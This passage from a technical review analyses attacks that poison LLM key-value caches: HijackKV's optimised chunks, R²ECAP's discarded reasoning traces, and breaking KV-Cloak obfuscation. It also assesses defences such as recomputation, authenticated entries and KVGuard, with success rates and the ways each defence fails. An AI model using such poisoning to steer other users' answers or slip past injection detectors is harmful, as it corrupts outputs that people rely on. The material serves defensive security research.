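The paper's headline figure, an average success rate of 94% in a single attempt, matches the average for answers that changed in any way. Counting only cases where the model gave the attacker's chosen answer, the average is 90%. This stricter measure is better because the accuracy column shows that harmless chunk reuse also changes some answers.

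Short answers made the attack easier. The researchers instructed the models to reply with an option or with one to three words, and for yes-or-no questions the target was the opposite of the correct answer, so nearly any change counted as a success. In the only longer task, writing programs, they poisoned shared files of coding instructions so that the model would begin with nonsense and spoil the program. This worked in 95.5% of cases on average, but it damages the output without steering it toward a chosen result. The paper's only complete example pairs a question about which of two people was born first with the name of a Japanese city as the correct answer, so at least one record seems to be mixed up.

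### Less reuse, longer conversations and other models

Poisoned states usually make up only part of a victim's prompt. When they covered 10% of the context, the model gave the attacker's answer 67% of the time, averaged over the four ways of reusing chunks. At 50% coverage, the rate was close to 100%. Chunk size, from 32 to 512 tokens, made little difference.

The effect fades slowly over a conversation. The success rate fell from 92% with no unrelated text between the poisoned passage and the question to 55% with 1,024 tokens of it and 47% with 2,048. Long unrelated text also lowers accuracy without an attack, from 73% to 65% for the same model, but that accounts for only a small part of the effect.

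The researchers prepared texts on Llama 3.1 8B and used them against other models to test an attack by someone without a copy of the victim's model. The accuracy figures are for the same question set, without cache reuse.

| Victim's model | Accuracy | Answer changed in any way | Attacker's chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 75% | 37% |
| Qwen3 14B | 85% | 65% | 39% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82% | 86% | 35% |
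| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 88% | 11% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52% | 90% | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39% | 92% | 16% |

An attacker who doesn't know the model can therefore spoil most answers but gets the answer they chose in about a third of cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that capable models represent text in similar ways, and that a text prepared on one therefore works on others of similar or greater ability. The results for the small models don't fit this explanation well. Llama 3.2 3B is slightly less accurate than Qwen3 4B but gave the attacker's answer four times as often.

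### Selective recomputation as a defence

*CacheBlend* (2024) uses selective recomputation to recover accuracy. This also removes some of the attacker's influence, because the server replaces some of the poisoned states with new ones computed in the victim's context.

At the usual settings, servers recompute too few reused tokens to stop the attack. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of reused tokens that the server recomputed, using Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over the three ways of choosing tokens, the model gave the attacker's answer 89% of the time at a share of 10%, 78% at 20%, 70% at 30% and 39% at 50%. Accuracy recovers with much less recomputation. With CacheBlend it reached 72% at a share of 30%, one point below a server that reuses nothing, and stayed there at higher shares. An operator who tunes the system for accuracy therefore has no reason to recompute more than 30%, although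 the attack still worked 73% of the time at that share.

When the server recomputed at least 20% of the tokens, choosing them at random gave better protection than either published method, CacheBlend or EPIC. At 50%, the attacker succeeded 31% of the time against random recomputation, 38% against CacheBlend and 49% against EPIC. The tokens that matter for accuracy are evidently not the same as those that carry the attack.

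The researchers then compared two methods at larger shares. One combines the rules of EPIC and CacheBlend, and the other recomputes the tokens that receive the most attention from the user's question. Resource use is given relative to the setting that uses the least.

| Share recomputed | Success against EPIC and CacheBlend combined | Cost | Success against attention-based choice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
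| 20% | 73.0% | 1.00 | 49.5% | 1.15 |
| 40% | 54.5% | 1.84 | 35.5% | 2.06 |
| 60% | 29.0% | 2.63 | 22.5% | 2.97 |
| 80% | 11.5% | 3.53 | 13.0% | 4.02 |

When the server recomputes only a small share of tokens, choosing them by the question's attention is clearly more efficient. It reduces the attack's success rate from 73% to about 50% with 15% more computation. Neither method stops the attack, even when the server recomputes 80% of the tokens and loses most of the time savings. One likely reason is that the model computes the new states while attending to the chunk's remaining stored states, so some of the poison can pass into them.

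Attackers can also prepare for recomputation. Including 10% recomputation in the search raised the success rate by up to 19%, even against servers that used a different recomputation method or recomputed a different share.

### Filters, compression and the researchers' advice

Zhang and colleagues tried two defences that delete suspicious cache entries. RobustKV, described earlier, removes the states that receive the least attention. CachePrune, a 2025 defence against malicious instructions hidden in documents, is unrelated to the 2026 system of the same name that shares harmless parts of a prompt. With half the cache deleted, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time. The poisoned states receive a lot of attention, so RobustKV keeps them. Compression methods that discard unimportant states also keep them, and the attack's success rate after compression averaged 97%.

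The researchers write that defences that examine text can't stop the attack. The victim's prompt does contain nothing unusual, but the attacker's request contains the optimised text, and a filter could look for a string of unrelated tokens before a well-known document. The researchers don't report testing such a filter. It would be less effective against ordinary language, which worked in up to 23.5% of cases.

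They advise servers to recompute the most influential states and compress the unimportant ones, so that most of what the model reads comes from the user's own request. They also advise servers not to reuse a chunk if recomputation shows that the stored states deviate too far from the new ones. This second check is untested, and it would be difficult because harmless changes of context already shift the states a good deal, and the researchers don't report whether poisoned states deviate further. A server could easily recognise a conditioned cache by recomputing the passage in isolation, but it would then have the plain cache and no need for the stored one.

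### Getting the poisoned chunk into the cache first

As with hash collisions, the attack works only if the harmful states are stored before the genuine ones. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the chunk was not yet cached. On a real server, a popular passage is probably already cached, while a rare one is easy to poison but seldom reused. They therefore expect the attack to work best on moderately popular material, such as shared documents, code files or the instruction files that agents load.

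An attacker can look for an opening by timing requests to check whether a chunk is already cached. In preliminary tests, one request showed this with 81.4% accuracy, and five attempts recognised 95.4% of cached chunks. However, each check may itself cache the chunk and close the opening. Servers that remove the oldest entries first regularly create openings, even for popular chunks, while keeping recently used entries protects those chunks.

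The researchers ran everything offline, with local models and their own implementation of the reuse methods. They also warned the founders of a company that sells position-independent reuse. It is unknown how often a planted chunk would survive and reach a victim on a busy service, and they say finding out would require records of real traffic.

### Caches that are meant to carry earlier reasoning

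Some newer systems deliberately keep the influence of earlier text on a chunk, which in HijackKV is a side effect the operator would prefer to avoid. *Log-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed reusing the cached states of a model's past reasoning to improve its answers to new questions. After a task with several steps, the system processes all the model's responses together and keeps only the cached states of the last one as a log. For a new question, it finds the three most similar logs, corrects the positions in their keys and puts their states before the prompt.

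The last response is short, but its states carry some of the reasoning because they were computed after all of it. Chen and colleagues tested whether this helps, using Llama 3.1 8B. On GPQA questions that were not in the store, accuracy was 18.5% without logs, 19.3% with a plain cache of the last response and 30.4% with the conditioned cache. The gain was smaller on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of difficult exam questions, where the three figures were 41.3%, 40.7% and 42.3%.

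An operator can therefore remove the earlier influence by storing plain caches, but this gives up most of the benefit. Logs can also cause errors without an attacker, because the researchers left wrong ones in the store. On one set of questions that need several facts, using logs corrected 64 wrong answers but made 56 right answers wrong.

### R²ECAP and the discarded trace

Zhu and colleagues' attack, whose name stands for Reused Reasoning-Cache Poisoning, uses two texts. The preceding trace R₁ is a piece of reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, for instance by quietly changing a condition of the task. The retained response R₂ gives the wrong answer in ordinary language or code, without the reasoning. The system processes R₁ and R₂ together, then discards R₁ and its states. It stores the conditioned cache KV(R₂ | R₁). The influence that survives is the difference between this and the plain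 cache:

Δ = KV(R₂ | R₁) − KV(R₂)

Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts a list in ascending order. The discarded reasoning contains an argument for descending order, and the retained response contains a function that sorts that way. When the system later retrieves this log for another user with a similar task, the model may write a function that sorts in descending order even though that user asked for ascending.

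The attacker can use the system only through chat and can't see the model's parameters or the shared store. But a user who is satisfied with an answer can add it to the store. The system checks the answer's text with a detector before storing it.

The researchers tested Gemma 2 9B, GLM-4 9B and Qwen2.5 7B on GPQA and two sets of programming tasks, MBPP and BigCodeBench. For GPQA, the attacker wanted the next option in the list, so B if the answer was A. For the programs, success meant working code that did one specified thing wrong, such as adding numbers instead of multiplying them. In the first experiment, the victim asked exactly the question the attacker had prepared for:

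| Model | GPQA | MBPP | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 73% | 57% | 61% |
| GLM-4 9B | 79% | 71% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 40% | 67% |

A simpler attack, which supplied the misleading reasoning but left the retained response to chance, reached at most 29% on GPQA and 12% on the programming tasks.

### How much of the effect comes from the cache

The simpler attack's failure raises a doubt about what R²ECAP demonstrates, because the retained response states the wrong answer. A model that reads a wrong solution to its own question may copy it without any hidden influence. In HijackKV, by contrast, the reused passage is entirely genuine.

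Zhu and colleagues addressed the doubt by comparing the conditioned cache with the plain cache of the same response. The conditioned cache had the higher success rate for all three models on all three task sets, and the difference was largest for programs. So the discarded reasoning adds something the visible text lacks, although the visible text accounts for part of the success.

A further test removed the wrong answer from the retained text. The researchers wrote pairs of reasoning traces that were identical except for the answer they favoured, and followed each trace with the same neutral passage. They took the difference between the passage's caches after the two traces and applied it to Qwen2.5 7B while the model processed the passage and a question. In 83 of 96 pairs, the model leaned towards the answer favoured by the trace that had produced the states. The shift roughly doubled the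 odds of one answer over the other on average, and the median shift raised them by about 40%. This is the cleanest evidence that a discarded trace leaves a specific influence in the cache, though the influence is modest. The test measured the model's preference between two given answers on small synthetic tasks, not what it would write freely.

### The comparison with HijackKV

Zhu and colleagues also ran HijackKV on their tasks. R²ECAP had a higher success rate in eight of the nine combinations of model and task set. The exception was Qwen on MBPP, where HijackKV succeeded 49% of the time and R²ECAP 40%. HijackKV's success rate ranged from 2% for Gemma on GPQA to 68% for GLM on GPQA.

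These rates are far below the roughly 90% that Zhang and colleagues measured, at least partly because the settings differed. Zhu and colleagues limited the search to 200 rounds instead of 250, and they describe the comparison as resource-constrained. They also asked for answers of up to 1,024 tokens, including whole programs with a particular fault, whereas Zhang and colleagues optimised their texts for answers of a few words. The comparison shows that HijackKV doesn't carry over easily to longer tasks, but not which attack would do better on short questions about documents.

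R²ECAP has practical advantages that don't depend on those settings. Preparing one attack took about 10 seconds, compared with about 800 for HijackKV, and needed no access to the model's internals. Because its texts are in ordinary language, an attacker could use the same pair on all three models. When the researchers moved HijackKV's texts from GLM to Gemma or Qwen, its success rate fell in every setting, for example from 49% to 29% for Qwen on MBPP.

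But 13 minutes of computing would not hinder an attacker much either. The bigger difference is that HijackKV leaves a genuine document in the cache, while R²ECAP leaves an answer that a reader could recognise as wrong.

### Retrieval from a store full of attacks

The second main experiment used log-augmented generation, with victims asking questions the attacker had not seen. Each question had something in common with those used to fill the store. For programs, this was the same kind of task and the same fault. For GPQA, it was a shared word such as "quantum". The system retrieved the three most similar logs for each question. The attack succeeded in 16% to 46% of cases:

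| Model | GPQA | MBPP | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 24% | 44% | 28% |
| GLM-4 9B | 22% | 46% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | 37% | 22% |

The GPQA figures are no better than chance. The questions have four options, and a model that answers a third of them correctly and spreads its mistakes evenly would pick the attacker's option about 22% of the time. Zhu and colleagues note that the models sometimes chose that option without any poisoned cache. The results for programs are more convincing, because a model rarely makes one particular mistake by accident. They come from 54 MBPP tasks and 50 BigCodeBench tasks, so the 46% figure for MBPP represents 25 programs.

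The store contained only attack samples, so every retrieved log was poisoned. In a shared store with thousands of benign logs, the attacker's entries would have to rank among the three most similar, and benign logs retrieved alongside them would probably weaken their effect. An attacker who writes about exactly the right topic might still rank highly, but the experiment doesn't measure how often.

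The researchers also built these caches by feeding the prepared texts directly to the model. They separately tested whether they could get a chat system to produce suitable texts, using 30 questions with three random starts each. Their search found a satisfactory pair within 20 calls in 94% of trials with two-round conversations, but in only 27% of trials with three rounds. Multiplying these rates by those in the table would give a rough success rate for the whole attack, but nobody has run it from start to finish.

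The detector flagged 1% of the retained responses, all on GPQA. It is a classifier that the security company ProtectAI trained to recognise prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in text to take control of a model. The low rate is unsurprising because the retained responses contain no such instructions. For programs, running the stored code against a few tests would be a better check, because the fault is in the code itself. Zhu and colleagues recommend inspecting everything that contributed to a cache, including the prompt and the discarded reasoning, before storing the cache. That would also apply to HijackKV, where the suspicious text is only in the attacker's request.

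### How many services are exposed

HijackKV needs a server that reuses chunks at any position, shares them between users and stores their states from ordinary requests. Zhang and colleagues describe position-independent reuse as already deployed, citing LMCache as an example. LMCache offers it, but operators have to turn it on. According to LMCache's *Configuration Reference*, the current server uses standard prefix caching by default. The older version, which runs inside the serving program, also leaves position-independent reuse off by default. Nvidia's instructions for running LMCache with Dynamo (*lm cache*) start the server without the feature. *LMCache* (2025), the project's technical report, presents LMCache's main purposes as reusing prefixes across requests and sharing caches between engines.

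Operators who turn the feature on seem to meet the remaining conditions. According to LMCache's *CacheBlend* page, the server can then reuse "any repeated text chunk". The example on LMCache's *Blending* page sends a prompt with three chunks, then reuses their states in a prompt with the chunks in another order. The server computed the later chunks with the earlier ones before them, so it stored conditioned caches. LMCache's description of the current software is consistent with this, since the server records a fingerprint of each chunk when it stores a request. The older version recomputes 15% of tokens by default. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of CacheBlend, the attack succeeded 89% of the time when 10% of tokens were recomputed and 81% of the time when 20% were.

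Giving each customer a different cache salt would stop the attack, because the victim's request would never match the attacker's chunk. This works only if the salt reaches the shared store, and in vLLM 0.9.2 it did not.

UCM, another open-source add-on, also reuses chunks. Its *CacheBlend* page describes this feature as part of a separate module that runs only on Nvidia's accelerators. The large commercial services whose caching researchers have examined use prefix caching, which prevents this attack. No one has published a count of installations that reuse chunks across users. The defaults suggest that such installations are a minority, mostly at companies that run their own document assistants, where the likely attacker is a colleague or a customer with an account.

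R²ECAP depends on a rarer kind of system. Chen and colleagues built their log store in advance from a fixed set of tasks and did not let users add to it. In Zhu and colleagues' threat model, a satisfied user adds a log to a shared store, but they name no service that works this way. They cite two other 2026 designs, AgentKVShift and ReasonCache, that reuse cached states from agents' memory or reasoning, so the idea is spreading among researchers. The SGLang patch in *Context Language Models* preserves the same kind of influence, but only within one session, so users can poison only their own conversations.

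The size of the models also limits both results. Zhu and colleagues tested no model above 9 billion parameters and list this as a limitation. Zhang and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter model, but only with texts prepared on a smaller model, and that larger model gave the attacker's answer 37% of the time.

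## What serving software checks at the end of 2026

To stop an attack on the cache, a server has to check whatever the attacker changes, which may be the text that a key identifies, the stored numbers or the context in which the model computed them. At the end of 2026, the main open-source serving programs check the text and a few facts about the model. None of the conditions in this table covers the stored numbers.

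| Program | Condition for using a cached state | Default | What the condition leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM's own cache | Same SHA-256 key for the text, images and adapter | On, but cache salts are off | Changes to a block after the model wrote it |
| SGLang 0.5.20 with its shared store, HiCache | Same tokens, adapter name and path, and salt if the request has one | On | Version and precision of the parameters; number format of the cache |
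| LMCache under vLLM | Same tokens, model name, number of accelerators, worker position and number format | On | Adapter, version of the parameters, salt |
| Mooncake under vLLM | Same tokens and general details of the model | On | Adapter, version of the parameters, salt |
| Nvidia's Dynamo, which moves caches with NIXL | Valid access key for the registered memory | On | What the transferred cache contains |

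The rows for SGLang, LMCache and Mooncake are based on work by Song, Cao and colleagues, who read Mooncake's code but did not test it. Yamamoto and Matsuura proposed a checksum on each reused block in vLLM's own cache, but the developers declined it.

SGLang reacts to some differences in format. When a stored block had a different data type than the server expected, SGLang by default waited for a load that never finished. Under a more permissive setting, it dropped the block and recomputed it. But when only the element type of the cache differed, SGLang loaded the states and misread them. Accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative then fell to about 47%, no better than guessing.

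Leaving the parameter version out of the key matters most during a model update. Song, Cao and colleagues started a server with a new version of a model while the store still held the old version's states. The server loaded outdated states for all 100 requests and scored 0.73, compared with 0.92 when the key included the version.

### What each protection proves

A checksum like the one in TCP reveals accidental changes, but an attacker can usually recompute it, so it detects tampering only if the attacker can't replace the stored checksum. Yamamoto and Matsuura keep the checksum in the server's own records, where a customer who flips a bit in accelerator memory can't reach it. In a shared store, an attacker with write access could replace both the block and its checksum.

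A message authentication code (MAC) is computed from the data and a secret key, so nobody without the key can produce a valid code for altered data. But every server that can check a code can also create one, so an attacker who takes over one decode server could forge entries for all the servers that use the same key. Digital signatures avoid this because the server that writes a block signs it with a private key, and the others need only the matching public key to check it, but a compromised prefill server could still sign false states.

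Encryption alone hides data but doesn't show whether someone has changed it. In counter mode, a common way to encrypt, flipping one bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the decrypted data. An attacker who knew how the server arranged a block could therefore reverse the sign of a chosen cached number without being able to read it. Authenticated encryption adds a message authentication code (MAC), which lets the server detect such changes.

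### KV-Cloak and the attack that broke it

Obfuscation is a cheaper way to hide a cache. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) showed that someone who can read cached states can reconstruct the user's prompt, and proposed KV-Cloak, which scrambles each block before it leaves the accelerator and unscrambles it afterwards. For a block of b tokens, the stored table is

C = S P (V M + A)

V holds the block's keys or values, one row per token. M is a secret rotation of the columns, and A adds a marker to one row so the server can later work out the original row order. P shuffles the rows at random, and S mixes them with another secret transformation. KV-Cloak draws a new shuffle for every block but reuses S, M and the marker across requests. A block of 16 tokens has 16! possible orders, about 21 trillion, and KV-Cloak's design relied on this number to prevent guessing.

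*When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this defense. If an attacker sends a prompt that repeats one token, all the rows of V in the first layer are identical, so shuffling them changes only the marker's position, and only 16 different stored tables remain. Subtracting one table from another cancels the repeated rows and exposes the marker and the secret transformations.

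An attacker needs about 54 blocks on average to see all 16 tables. In tests, a prompt of 1,024 tokens was enough in 60 of 100 trials, and one of 2,048 tokens was enough in all 100. With the recovered secrets, the researchers identified every token in the complete blocks of 3,000 real prompts, across 11 models. They did not recover the order of tokens within each block, and a language model that guessed the order placed only 29% of tokens correctly. But given the rest of the request and 100 candidates for a password, card number or similar value, they picked the right one 97.5% of the time.

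The attacker must be able to read the stored cache and send a request that uses the same secrets as the victim's. Changing the secrets reduced recovery to 0.4% until the researchers repeated the calibration. KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the flaw on 17 November 2026.

KV-Cloak was designed to protect confidentiality and gives little protection against tampering. Its default transformations preserve lengths, so a random change to the stored table generally becomes a change of about the same size in the restored one. The scrambling would make it harder to insert chosen content, but an attacker who only wants to spoil an answer could do so without knowing the secrets.

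### Confidential computing and the links between machines

Confidential computing runs software in a protected environment that the machine's operator can't read or modify, and lets a customer verify which software is running there. Some of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs support it. It could prevent a cloud provider's staff or a compromised host system from altering cached blocks while they are in protected memory.

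Protected environments on two machines don't by themselves protect the link or store between them. The serving software must encrypt and authenticate a cache before it leaves, and the receiving environment must check it before the model uses it. The two environments also need a way to share the encryption key without revealing it to the host. Confidential computing doesn't correct errors inside the protected software, so a server in such an environment would still accept a colliding cache key or a poisoned chunk.

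### What an authenticated cache entry must cover

A valid code over the stored numbers alone would let an attacker copy a genuine block to the wrong place. The code must also cover the circumstances in which the server may use the block:

tag = MAC(secret key; model, tokens, preceding text, tenant, place, freshness, stored numbers)

| Field | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Model, including its version, precision and adapter | The server loads states that another model computed |
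| Tokens in the block | An attacker stores a genuine block under another text's key |
| Preceding text | The server mistakes a conditioned cache for one computed after different text |
| Tenant | One customer's entry is valid for another |
| Place: layer, key or value, block number, number format | An attacker swaps genuine pieces, such as two layers |
| Freshness | An attacker restores an entry that the operator has withdrawn |
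| Stored numbers | An attacker changes the states directly |

The server must also combine these fields unambiguously. If it just joined them, a model called "a1" with tenant "2" would produce the same bytes as a model called "a" with tenant "12". Wu and colleagues require this for lookup keys too, and Song, Cao and colleagues avoid the problem by writing the length of each field before its contents.

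Reliable values for the fields can be hard to obtain. Two servers may give the same adapter different internal numbers, and an adapter's name stays the same when somebody replaces its file. In SGLang, Song, Cao and colleagues therefore identify an adapter by a fingerprint of its contents, which takes about a second to compute for a 40 MB adapter. In vLLM, separate parts of the program look up and write blocks. If only one part includes a new field, their keys never match and the server silently stops reusing blocks.

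Freshness usually matters little for prefix blocks. If all the other fields match, an old block is as good as a new one, because the same model computes practically the same states for the same text. Freshness becomes important after an incident, when the operator wants to invalidate everything a compromised server wrote. Changing the secret key does this at once.

VeilKV, a system built by Yi and colleagues, encrypts the stored bytes with AES, a standard cipher, and then adds an authentication tag (MAC). For a prefix that several customers share, the tag covers the model, tokenizer, text, layer, number format and sharing policy, among other details. The private remainder of a prompt is also tied to its owner and a number that the system accepts only once. Each tag also covers the previous one, so nobody can attach a block to a different prefix. The published list of fields doesn't mention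 adapters or the parameter version separately, so an operator would have to include them in the model's identity.

The researchers altered the fields, changed stored bytes and cut entries short, and VeilKV rejected all 493,640 altered entries before the model used them. It also rejected reused request numbers after a restart. In vLLM 0.8.5, two small models produced exactly the same scores and tokens from restored caches as from unprotected ones, over six generated tokens. The prototype only simulates the hardware that would guard its keys, and its protection relies on the assumption that an attacker can't restore an older copy of its list of used numbers.

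Covering more fields also increases storage, because entries that servers used to share become separate. In one of Song, Cao and colleagues' tests, storing the same 12 prefixes for four model configurations took 856 MB instead of 214 MB. Once the entries no longer fit in the available space, the wait for the first token rose from 24 to 65 milliseconds and throughput fell from 42 to 15 requests a second.

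### The cost of authenticating a gigabyte

Yi and colleagues timed VeilKV with Llama 3.1 8B on an Nvidia A100. They stored the cache as 32-bit numbers, which doubles its size to 256 KiB per token. For prompts of 512 to 767 tokens, checking and restoring the cache took a median of 494 milliseconds. A prompt in the middle of that range has about 168 MB of cache, so the rate is roughly 340 MB a second. At that rate, a gigabyte would take about three seconds.

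A gigabyte holds this model's cache for an 8,000-token prompt in the usual 16-bit format. Song, Pang and colleagues estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model on the same type of GPU computes these states at 45 microseconds per token, so recomputing the cache takes 0.36 seconds at that rate. Checking the cache with this prototype would therefore take about eight times as long as recomputing it.

Larger models need more computation for each gigabyte of cache. Ou and Lentz (2026) measured waits for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on Nvidia H200 GPUs in *Callo*, a system for sessions whose text changes. The median request that missed the cache needed prefill for 3,100 tokens, which is also about a gigabyte by the cache size formula. Requests waited 1.7 seconds on average for their states, including any queueing and transfer between machines. Three seconds is still too slow, but the gap is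 much smaller.

These figures reflect the prototype more than authentication in general. VeilKV's time includes encryption and copying between the accelerator and main memory, and a MAC alone would take less time. Modern processors have built-in AES instructions, so optimised code could probably run much faster. Checking would have to exceed about 3 GB a second to save time for the 8-billion-parameter model. KV-Cloak restored a cache in about 50 milliseconds at every prompt length tested, because it works entirely on the accelerator, but it doesn't check for changes.

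### Why authentication does not stop poisoning

In a poisoning attack, the server computes the harmful state itself and would authenticate it like any other. The tag would correctly show that one of the operator's servers produced the state and that nobody has changed it since. Zhu and colleagues exclude forged states from their threat model for R²ECAP.

The tag could cover the text that preceded the passage, but this helps only if the server also requires the victim's prompt to begin with the same text. That requirement is strict prefix matching, which needs no cryptography. The other remedies, separating tenants and recomputing reused tokens, don't depend on authentication either, and each gives only partial protection.

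Authentication could still help with the clean-up. If each tag identified the customer whose request produced the entry, an operator who found a poisoned chunk could delete everything else stored because of that customer's requests.

### KVGuard, a tool for finding cache bugs

Bugs in serving software can also corrupt cached states. *KVGUARD* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects 29 such bugs from the histories of vLLM and SGLang. In one vLLM bug, two requests shared a block containing the words "It is". The scheduler moved one request's writing position back too far, so the states of its next word, "job", overwrote those of "is". Every later request with the same beginning then read the wrong states. vLLM isn't supposed to overwrite full blocks, but a bug like this can break that convention without an attacker.

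Ordinary memory checkers miss these errors because the whole cache is a single allocation, and a write to the wrong block still lands inside it. KVGuard keeps a small record for each block of which requests may read or write it and which positions the server has filled since it last assigned the block. It checks these records at five points:

1. when the server allocates, shares or frees a block;
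2. when it builds a request's block table;
3. when it prepares the copy of that table for the accelerator;
4. when a program on the accelerator looks up a block in the table;
5. when that program reads or writes a cached state.

For transfers between machines, the sender also reports how many positions it wrote, so the receiver doesn't treat missing ones as filled.

KVGuard detected all 29 known bugs when the researchers reproduced them, reported nothing on the corrected versions, and found eight new problems:

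| Program | New problem |
|---|---|
| vLLM | A block table keeps outdated entries after the server evicts old blocks |
| vLLM | The server reuses blocks too early after it rejects part of a streamed prompt |
| vLLM | A request waits forever for a cache load although blocks are free |
| SGLang | The server saves a model state that nothing had written |
| SGLang | Several answers to one prompt share a transfer channel, and their caches land in each other's blocks |
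| SGLang | The server runs a finished request again after freeing its memory |
| SGLang | A session keeps a model state from beyond the text it retains |
| SGLang | The server frees a cancelled request's cache while another machine is still reading it |

Some of these had no visible effect in the researchers' tests, but one leaves a vLLM request waiting forever. The researchers submitted a fix for each of the eight.

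Cheong and colleagues present KVGuard as a tool for testing new versions and investigating faults, or for running on a small sample of production machines. It adds a check to every cache access. With a 14-billion-parameter model, this lengthened the time per output token by 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang. But with a 1-billion-parameter model and long prompts, generation was up to 10.8 times slower. In one test, Nvidia's general memory checker slowed vLLM by a factor of 116, compared with 2.1 for KVGuard.

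KVGuard also trusts the requests and data it receives from the server. It does not cover hash collisions, because a server that returns a colliding block breaks no access rules. It would accept a poisoned chunk for the same reason. An attacker could also bypass it by altering memory from outside the instrumented programs.

### Callo, which checks drafts against fresh states

Coding agents often edit the earlier part of a long conversation, for instance to replace old tool outputs with placeholders. The cached states after the edit are then out of date, and the user has to wait while the server recomputes them. Callo uses the old states to start the answer early:

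1. The decode machine moves the old states to their new positions and computes states for any new text.
2. The model drafts an answer from this provisional cache while a prefill machine computes the correct states.
3. When the correct states have arrived, the model checks all the drafted tokens in one pass and keeps them up to the first that differs from its own choice.
4. It continues the answer from there.

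Ou and Lentz built Callo for speed. On software engineering tasks with three models, it made requests 1.05 to 1.19 times as fast as vLLM at moderate load. Its design also prevents an outdated state from changing the answer, because a wrong draft only adds delay. Nobody has tested it, but the same procedure could let a server draft from a reused chunk of uncertain origin and confirm the result against states computed in the user's own context. The server would still do all the computation that chunk reuse is meant to save, so the only gain would be a shorter wait.

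Callo wouldn't protect against every altered cache. It reuses states from the ordinary prefix cache for the text before the edit, so a tampered block there would affect both the draft and the check. The correct states also cross a link between machines. In separate test runs, Ou and Lentz compared fingerprints of the received states with their sources and found no mismatch in 1,928 checks. They did this to test whether their software worked, and left the checks out of the timed runs.

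The measurements also show that a rejected draft would be a poor sign of poisoning. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the next token predicted from old states matched the one from fresh states at 98.3% of positions, but whole drafts of 32 tokens passed only 65% of the time. Even drafts made from the correct states passed only 80% of the time, because rounding differs between generating tokens one at a time and checking them together. A server that treated every rejection as an attack would therefore raise many false alarms.

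### Attack routes and protections

The last table compares the attacks with the protections. "T" marks an outcome that researchers measured, sometimes with simulated attacks, and "I" marks one inferred from how the attack and the protection work. "Limits" means the attack reaches fewer people. In this table, authenticated entries carry a tag that the server checks when it loads a block from a store or a link. The check does not require the preceding text to match. For poisoned reasoning traces, several cells are marked "partly" because removing the hidden influence can still leave a visible wrong answer.

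| Protection | Hash collision | Altered entry in a store | Altered transfer | Overwritten accelerator memory | Bit flip in a shared block | Poisoned text chunk | Poisoned reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 keys | Yes (I) | No (I) | No (I) | No (I) | No (I) | No (I) | No (I) |
| Separate tenants | Limits (I) | Limits (I) | No (I) | No (I) | Limits (I) | Limits (I) | Limits (I) |
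| Checksum at each reuse | No (I) | No, if stored beside the block (I) | No, if sent with the block (I) | Partly (I) | Yes (T) | No (I) | No (I) |
| Authenticated entries | Yes (I) | Yes (T) | Yes (I) | No (I) | No (I) | No (I) | No (I) |
| KV-Cloak | No (I) | Partly (I) | Partly (I) | No (I) | No (I) | No (I) | No (I) |
| Confidential computing | No (I) | No (I) | No (I) | Partly (I) | Unknown | No (I) | No (I) |
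| Strict prefix matching | No (T) | No (I) | No (I) | No (I) | No (T) | Yes (I) | Partly (I) |
| Selective recomputation | Partly (I) | Partly (I) | Partly (I) | No (I) | Partly (I) | Partly (T) | Partly (I) |
| Drafting, then checking against fresh states | No (I) | No (I) | No (I) | No (I) | No (I) | Yes (I) | Partly (I) |
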